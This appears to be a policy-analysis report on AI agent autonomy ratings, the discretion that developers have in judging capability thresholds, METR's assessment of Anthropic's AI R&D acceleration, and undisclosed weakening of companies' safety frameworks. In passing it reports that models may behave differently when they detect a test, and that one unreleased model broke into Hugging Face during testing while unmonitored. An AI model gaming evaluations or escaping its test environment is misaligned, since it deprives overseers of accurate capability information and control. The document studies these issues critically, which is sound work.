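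Default settings can also make an agent's autonomy rating too low. A developer can ship an agent that asks for approval by default, rate it at L4, and include an option to approve everything automatically. If most users find the approvals tedious and turn that option on, most copies of the agent will run at L5 even though they are documented as L4, and the developer can still truthfully say that it designed the agent to ask.

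The European Commission's draft sets a stricter standard for human review, but only under the exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions. "Proper" review under that exemption has to be meaningful and comprehensive, and the software has to give the reviewer information about each discrepancy instead of just flagging it. A user with 18 seconds for a difficult case could hardly meet that standard.

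### Ordinary automation sold as an agent

Sellers also have reasons to overstate autonomy. Yew and colleagues use the term "AI-washing" for marketing products as AI when they run on human labour or simple programmed rules. The word "agent" is open to the same misuse, because customers will pay for products described that way and the Act attaches no duties to the word.

A list of a product's tasks won't show whether its provider has overstated its autonomy by calling it an agent. Nannini and colleagues say finance agents do jobs such as extracting data from invoices, checking it against purchase orders, sending the invoice for approval and triggering payment, but a fixed program can do all of these. On their account, an agent should differ from such a program in that it breaks a goal into steps, chooses and uses outside tools, carries out the steps without approval for each one, changes things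 in the world and adjusts its plan to the results.

The difference shows when something goes wrong, such as when an invoice has no matching purchase order. The fixed program stops or follows whatever branch its programmers wrote for this case. An agent might search the company's email for the order, find that the supplier mistyped the number and try again. A buyer can test both products in a few minutes with its own invoices, preferably ones the seller hasn't seen.

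Calling a fixed program an agent probably doesn't bring it under the AI Act. The Act's definition leaves out systems that follow only rules written by people, and advertising counts as evidence of a product's purpose, not of how it works. A seller could therefore promise customers an autonomous agent and tell an authority, correctly, that the product isn't an AI system. EU consumer protection law still applies to false claims about the product. Yew and colleagues describe a related trick, "reverse AI-washing", in which a firm wraps AI in ordinary software and argues that the result falls outside the Act.

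In the notch model, one developer weighed a tier's benefits against its burdens, but here the seller gets the higher price and the customer bears the burdens. A customer that believes the brochure may let the program process invoices unsupervised, and if 5% of 10,000 invoices have errors, 500 suppliers go unpaid until somebody notices. A cautious customer that rated the program as an L5 agent under the ARC framework could also lose money, because it might pay an outside firm to validate a script that can only do what its programmers wrote.

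## Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

Companies' capability thresholds cover abilities that are hard to test, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon or double the pace of AI research. The developer usually runs the tests and decides what the results mean. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, it has to choose a test, draw out the model's ability, set the score that counts, weigh conflicting evidence and get its leaders to sign off, with some discretion at every step.

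### Choosing the test

Developers can rarely test a dangerous ability directly. Having a novice try to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help would be too dangerous, so testers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods. A substitute can be easier or harder than the real task, and experts can disagree about which it is.

Anthropic's first policy specified in advance a proxy for autonomous ability, a set of placeholder tasks representing work that takes an expert two to eight hours. By October 2024 the company had replaced them. Anthropic acknowledged that the old policy might have required it to revise the policy before changing the tasks, but thought the new tasks tested the same ability better. The new tasks may well be better, but a developer that can change tests at its own discretion could also choose one that its model is more likely to fail.

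Even with many tests, someone has to decide which results matter most. In September 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days of access to run a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem of weighing many results is getting worse and that AI research abilities are becoming harder to measure.

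### How hard the testers try

A model's score also depends on elicitation. Two basic techniques are chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which it attempts a task N times and the testers keep the best attempt. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 10% of its attempts, testers could truthfully report a score of about 10% by giving it one attempt at each problem, or about 65% (1 − 0.9^10) by giving it ten.

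Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as these, though it thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. In response, it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that teams would not have to rush. This is sensible, since rushed testing makes models look weaker than they are, but it also gives a model more time to improve between tests.

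Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a team stopped elicitation because it ran out of time or because it had the answer it wanted, and the team itself may not know. As with the German banks, the result could be biased without outright fraud if each extra week makes expensive safeguards more likely.

### What a failed test can show

A model that completes a dangerous task once has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test. If it fails, the testers know only that they didn't find the ability with the tools and attempts they used.

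Suppose a model succeeds at the task on 3% of attempts and the testers run it 20 times. There is a 54% chance that it fails every time (0.97^20). An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming the attacker is no better at prompting than the testers were. Someone may later find a better prompt, connect the model to new tools or train it further. Models may also perform differently when they detect a test.

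A model's failure on a capability test has to count for something, or every model would end up in the top tier. A failure is stronger evidence when the testers worked hard, had tools as good as an attacker's and saw the model fall far short. What happens after release is also evidence, though it comes too late to help decide whether to release the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed, partly because as of May there were still no public reports of the model automating research in any key field.

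### Cut-offs, expert judgement and sign-off

Testers also have to decide what result would count as crossing the threshold. On a benchmark this is a score. Anthropic's February report also used a survey of how its staff used the model, where the cut-off could be a single "yes" or a majority. METR thought the survey was poorly framed, had too few respondents and offered answer options that were too coarse. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which could matter a lot in a small survey if a single "yes" would be enough to cross the threshold.

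Different kinds of evidence often conflict, so experts have to weigh them. METR reached the same verdict as Anthropic on Opus 4.6 but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of what Anthropic relied on was not public, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Six months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold because of acceleration, without having a model that could replace its researchers.

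The leaders who sign off on whether a model has crossed a threshold know how the decision will affect the business. A tester may not know that a launch is three weeks away or that a competitor has just released something better, but a chief executive does. Leaders also control the public wording of the decision, which can matter a great deal when the result is close to the threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

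The threshold for accelerating AI research is the hardest to test for, because it concerns the pace of a whole field or company. It is also one of the most important because, as Anthropic points out in its policy, AI that speeds up AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers the policy covers.

| Version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| **2.0** (October 2024) | Full automation of entry-level AI research, or a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling" |
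| **2.1** (March 2025) | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds |
| **3.0** (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| **3.1** (April 2026) | The same, with progress defined as growth in overall AI capabilities |
| **3.4** (July 2026) | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress that the company observes or expects and that is plausibly due to AI |

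Version 2.1 separated the ability to do a junior researcher's job from the ability to change the pace of the whole field because they call for different safeguards. A model might gain the first ability long before the second.

The lower of the two thresholds lasted less than a year. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold in version 3.0. A sceptic could say that Anthropic removed a threshold just as its models were reaching it. Anthropic's best reply is that it kept the main duty to explain the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 has a separate threshold for AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage, and Anthropic has to cover that risk in its regular reports.

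Version 3.0 also acknowledged that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research might be sensible. Without them, Anthropic had one high threshold and no official stage before it.

### Why the April clarification mattered

In April, Anthropic settled on overall capabilities, rather than researcher productivity, as the quantity that has to double. An estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much the two differ. It can be combined with the policy's illustration, in which doubled progress multiplies effective computing power by 81 in a year instead of the normal 9.

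If hardware still only triples, as in a normal year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient instead of 3 times. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, this is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour.

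Cotra allows for other assumptions and gets about 4 to 9. She raises her guess to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. That is close to her guess, but it is weak evidence because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Under the same assumptions, researchers who were only twice as productive would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast. Effective computing power would then grow about 14-fold in a year, far short of 81-fold, and overall progress would be only about 20% faster than normal.

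Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-2026 may have depended on the choice of reading. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR, where he works, disagree. If he is right, Anthropic had already passed the threshold on the productivity reading, while its August risk report could still put the acceleration in overall progress below 2.

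People can misunderstand a threshold even when it is carefully defined. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters predicted whether the pace of AI progress would triple. METR defined this as a two-year period in which effective computing power grew by at least as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Some forecasters' explanations suggested that they had understood tripling differently.

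### The July 2026 rewrite

Version 3.4 added another way to meet the threshold, based on the company's overall pace of progress, whatever any single model can do. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect a year with as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. It must be plausible that AI automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress further if it continues.

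The baseline also changed. Version 3.0 used the fixed period 2018–2024, which keeps a threshold's meaning constant. Version 3.4 uses both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. If that fastest pace was 1.5 times the 2018–2024 average, progress would have to reach 3 times that average to count as doubled, instead of 2 times.

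This makes the threshold harder to reach, but for a good reason. Otherwise, a company that doubled its pace by buying more chips would cross a threshold meant to detect something else. The word "expect" makes the threshold easier to reach, because Anthropic can act on a forecast before the data confirm it. Both changes also require more judgement, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so the company has to estimate it.

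Anthropic disclosed the updated threshold in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which lists it among the changes since the previous report.

### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar threshold. The company used to describe it as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It later dropped the "2x" example and replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates".

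If the baseline period has no fixed dates, the baseline can rise as AI begins to contribute to progress. Suppose AI progress ran at a pace of 1 in each year from 2020 to 2024, then 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026. The 2026 pace is double the 2020–2024 rate, which matches the old example. But the average from 2020 to 2026 is about 1.2, so someone who counted all seven years as "history" would calculate a speedup of only about 1.65 times. The new wording allows that choice of years, though it doesn't require it.

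Google DeepMind could answer that "e.g." never made 2x a firm rule, and that a precise number is misleading if nobody can measure the pace precisely. METR's attempt to measure it at Anthropic lends the second point some support. But the old wording at least gave outsiders a number and a period to debate.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models for the analysis.

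METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

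The result depends heavily on which models and methods go into the analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier estimate, made before METR could add the latest internal models, was about 1.7.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, without the latest internal ones | About 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, with the latest internal ones | 1.9 |
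| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either way, a threshold of 2 is well within the range of uncertainty, so an honest analyst could conclude either that it has been crossed or that it hasn't.

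The threshold also requires that AI be a plausible cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but stressed that it was unsure. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

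Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and describe in general terms what was missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models.

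### Just below two

METR also compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

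METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.5. The difference between 1.97 and 2 was meaningless given the uncertainty, but it put the company on the more favorable side of 2.

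METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low on 15 July, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed it. They disagreed about this despite largely agreeing about the pace of progress.

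### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. It filed the first version on 26 October. In an amendment on 2 November, the company said it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it said it had determined that it had crossed the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from its current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

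One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document that reports the model's test results) that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research staff.

Both statements can be true because the July policy allows the threshold to be met in two ways. The system card describes what one model can do, while the prospectus describes how fast Anthropic expects its models to improve, which depends on several models, the people using them and the computing power available. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, gained 19 in the past year and will gain 25 in the next, mostly because of AI. The company can then expect the pace of improvement to double even though no model it has today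 could replace its researchers.

The July version allows for the overall pace of progress, so a company can be over the threshold while each of its models remains under it. This would have been harder to explain under version 3.0, which based the threshold on whether "a model could compress" two years of progress into one. The change fits the way AI research speeds up, but a customer who reads only the system card for Mythos 5.2 will not learn that the company has crossed the threshold.

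Anthropic also has different incentives when writing a prospectus than when launching a product. Investors can sue a company that hides a known risk, which gives it a reason to disclose early. Some investors may also be attracted by a company whose research is accelerating. Both incentives would push Anthropic towards saying it had met the threshold, so the determination is not clear evidence that it would reach the same conclusion if doing so were expensive.

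### What the determination required

The determination did not require Anthropic to stop training or delay a release. The policy sets out what the company plans to do at this threshold:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats from people or from AI systems;
- assess its models' tendencies systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
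- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined;
- report on all this, with review by at least one outside expert.

Some of this work had begun before the determination. For example, Anthropic said in April that it had launched the planned security projects. The logging could become important if AI does more of the research, because, according to the prospectus, the company may lose sight of processes that people then find hard to understand or control.

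The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should make a strong case that even the best-resourced states could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not misuse them to do so. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, but it has promised to follow them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

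In the notch model's terms, K was small because the determination added few new burdens. Anthropic therefore had less reason to stay below the threshold, but crossing it also changed little about how the company had to behave. As of 12 November, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no announcement of the determination in its newsroom or on its policy page.

### Verdicts that outsiders can't check

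The best argument for relying on judgement is that a fixed test would probably have given an answer later. Benchmark trends show acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Anthropic used its judgement to place itself above the threshold before the index reached 2, whereas a rule requiring a 2 would have kept it below the threshold even at 1.9.

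A fixed test also has to be right from the start. Anthropic said in February that it could not yet give highly specific details of the evaluations that would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It replaced the autonomy tasks in its first policy after about a year. There is also a real argument for secrecy, because publishing the evidence for faster research could help competitors accelerate, which is the danger the threshold is meant to address.

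But the same discretion could have kept Anthropic below the threshold, and in August it arguably did. Outsiders who read the public report then could not have known that the private one described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR learned this because Anthropic gave it access, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

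The November determination is harder to check than the August figure. METR could compare the August figure with existing data, but the determination depends on forecasts, and METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models. The prospectus doesn't specify the models, the expected acceleration or the date by which Anthropic expects it. If progress slowed in 2027, Anthropic could say either that its forecast had been wrong or that the acceleration was still to come, and outsiders would have no published prediction to test either claim against.

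## How companies' published thresholds change between versions

A company that decides whether its model has crossed a threshold can usually rewrite the threshold as well. A lenient edit to the framework has wider effects than a lenient reading of one model's test results, because it applies to every later model. Few people compare two versions of a policy line by line, so most readers learn what changed from the company's own changelog, announcement or redline (a copy with every edit marked).

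In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much those accounts leave out. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of safety frameworks from the twelve developers that have one. Five had issued only one version. For the other seven, Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

### How the study counts a silent change

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a company binds itself to do something, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. "Relocated" means that the commitment now appears only in another document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted commitments with no counterpart in the older version as additions.

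A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how firmly the company is bound, what it discloses, or what follows from a result. Renumbering a section is therefore not material. Google DeepMind made a material change when it first wrote that its safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing and later wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

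Zhu then asked what someone who read only the company's account would learn about each material change. The change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment moved and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without the direction or substance of the change. If the account doesn't identify even the group, the change is silent. This gives two rates:

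- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes
- lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it moved from version 2.2 of its policy to version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partially announced and 27 as silent. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 31%, and the strict rate, which also counts the partially announced ones, is 67%.

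The standard for "announced" is fairly generous. Version 3.0 dropped version 2.2's provision for deleting a model's weights. Anthropic didn't mention this provision in its announcement, but it did explain that it was replacing hard unilateral commitments with more achievable ones, and Zhu accepted that as an announcement. Version 3.0 also dropped the requirement to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. The announcement gave the schedule for the new Risk Reports but didn't mention that the old trigger was gone, so that change counts as only partially announced.

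### What the companies' accounts leave out

Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. The last column of this table gives the share of material changes, excluding additions, in which the company weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0** | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
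| **Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0** | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| **OpenAI beta to 2** | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| **Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0** | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| **Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1** | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| **Meta 1.1 to 2** | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| **Microsoft 1 to 2026** | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| **Naver 2024 to 2.0** | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| **All eight** | 392 | 64% | 30% | 78% |

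xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu had nothing to compare the changes with and left them out of both rates. The four revisions contain 88 material changes, and counting all of these as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

With xAI included, companies weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of 306 traced changes, or 75%. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, their share falls to about 48% of all material changes. The counts alone aren't enough to determine which figure is fairer, because dropping one promise to pause may matter more than adding ten promises to write reports.

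On the strict standard, companies made 70% of weakenings silently, against 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about equally likely to leave out the two kinds of change altogether, but they were vaguer about weakenings. Microsoft, for example, used to review its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. It described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without stating whether reviews became more or less frequent. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

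Longer accounts weren't clearly better. Those with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but eight revisions are too few to be sure. A redline shows every change by construction. Zhu found that Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, while the two written summaries published with it left two of the five silent on the strict standard. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions but not for version 3.0, its largest. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark almost every line, though, and readers would still have to work out which edits mattered.

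Anthropic's versions 2.2 and 3.0 are both public, so anyone can compare them, but such comparisons aren't always possible. The changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework, written to meet legal duties, covers four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an edited file that was still called version 1.1. The old text covered models that would "match or" exceed the most capable existing ones. Meta deleted "match or", so a model that only matched them was no longer covered.

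### How far to trust the numbers

A Claude model coded the changes first, and Zhu, who had also written the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the doubtful cases. No other person coded the changes. The checks were three repeat runs, a blind recoding of the disputed cases and a second coding of fifty cases by two other Claude models. All the coding models came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Anthropic's rates are neither the best nor the worst in the table, but this doesn't rule out a bias that all the models share.

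The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less well on whether the company had announced it. On that last question, the two other models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below the 0.667 that the method's creator requires even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was between "announced" and "partially announced".

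The lenient rate also fell, from 53% before Zhu re-examined the cases on which the repeat runs disagreed to 30% at the end of the study, mostly because changes moved from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict rate counts both groups, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. On the fifty-case sample, the other two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. It is therefore safer to describe the strict rate as "more than half" than as "64%", and the lenient rate deserves less confidence.

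Both rates also depend on how finely a policy is divided. If a company loosens three related duties and its changelog mentions only one, counting each duty gives two silent changes out of three, while counting the section as a unit gives none. Zhu repeated the calculation by section and got a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%.

The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is based on only 54 strengthenings. It appears in seven of the eight revisions, but in Anthropic's version 3.0 it is 77% against 75%, and the 75% is three changes out of four. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual.

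Zhu stresses that a silent change isn't evidence of concealment. The people who write a changelog usually planned the revision, so they may describe its main themes and overlook the individual promises that changed. That would explain why changelogs are vague in general, but not why they are vaguer about weakened commitments. Zhu thinks this difference fits an older finding that organisations display formal rules to outsiders while working differently inside. A more innocent explanation is that staff are proud of what they have added and write about it in more detail.

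### Three commitments that changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no threshold yet. Its only entry was cyber operations, meaning the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic said it would consult experts, test its models for this ability before or after release, and record any notable results.

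Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has neither the list nor a cyber threshold. Zhu classifies the loss of the list as a silent removal. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, also found no explanation for it, or for the removal of radiological and nuclear risks. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), no entry after Version 3.0 mentions cyber operations either.

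Just over six months after Anthropic dropped its cyber category, OpenAI placed Astra in its Critical tier because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic may still track the risk elsewhere, because its compliance framework covers four categories of systemic risk and OpenAI's equivalent document lists cyber offence as one of its four. But readers of the main policy would have to guess this, since Anthropic didn't say in its announcement of version 3.0 where the cyber work had gone.

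In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. Version 2, from April 2025, has only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. According to Zhu, none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions this change. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus, stronger requirements and clearer guidance.

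In the same revision, OpenAI announced some weakenings clearly. It wrote in the changelog that it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It also explained that it stopped tracking persuasion because those risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found that reason unconvincing. He could judge it because OpenAI had published it, whereas nobody can assess Anthropic's reason for dropping cyber operations.

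OpenAI was still applying Version 2 to Astra in September 2026, although it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Constantin reports that one unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In May, OpenAI had published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a companion document on its legal duties, in which it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The companion document has a section on input from external experts, so some of the 2023 promise may have returned there.

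The third case is xAI, whose December 2025 framework required that, before release, a model have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. The June 2026 version replaces this condition with general criteria for judging, with a margin of security, whether each risk is acceptable. The new criteria apply to more risks, and the old condition was lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have met it. But an outsider could run MASK to check whether a model met the old condition. The new criteria include no number or named test, so xAI alone decides whether a model meets them.

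In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind also removed a number from its threshold for AI research and narrowed the wording about accelerating AI development from "can or has been used" to "has been used". Its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The newest version in Zhu's collection is 3.1, from April 2026.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic announced the most disputed change, which came in version 3.0 of its policy. The company used to describe the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. It also moved the strictest security standards, which would protect a model from theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections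 it already had in place.

In its announcement, Anthropic argued that parts of the old policy had worked. It said that having to comply had pushed its teams to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that competitors had adopted similar frameworks. The company had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it said this had mostly failed.

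One reason for the change was that it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but its results were also unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The other reason was that the US federal government had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety rules.

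Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply with them easily, but doing so would have defeated their purpose.

In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

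Williams and Freund report a further reason, which follows directly from the notch model. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Lower obligations reduce K and make it easier to give an honest verdict, but they also make the verdict less useful because it leads to less action.

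Anthropic's old commitment was always conditional. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from 2024 a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, says that Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might, though he grants that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself irrevocably.

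In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would pause scaling, delay deployment or both if its safety measures fell behind. In the 2024 version, it weakened this to a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and let its leaders approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog, where Anthropic instead wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment". Anthropic could reply that the temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance, and that version 2.2 still required a pause in training in some cases. Even so, a reader who trusted the changelog would have had no reason to look for a difference.

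The 2026 rewrite also reversed the default. Before, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The old rule kept the strict safeguards in place when Anthropic couldn't tell what its competitors were doing, and the new one doesn't require them in that case.

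### Is it better to drop a promise than to break it?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later changed their minds. They compare three courses that Anthropic could have taken. The first was to keep the promise and pause, which by Anthropic's own account would have meant losing its place at the frontier. The second was to keep the promise and later use the footnote, which would have given the company a reason to play down the risk that its models added. The third was to drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow.

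Anthropic instead offers mostly information. Its Risk Reports assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic says it will grade itself on, though it says they are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund value both, but point out that the company still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also fear that competitors will cite the rewrite to weaken their own promises without publishing anything similar.

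Their argument depends on the old promise having been nearly worthless, and they say they already thought a pause was unlikely. But even an unreliable promise has some effect. They acknowledge that breaking it publicly would have embarrassed Anthropic and drawn regulators' attention. Anthropic will probably provoke less of a reaction if it admits to high risk in a Risk Report and defends deployment anyway.

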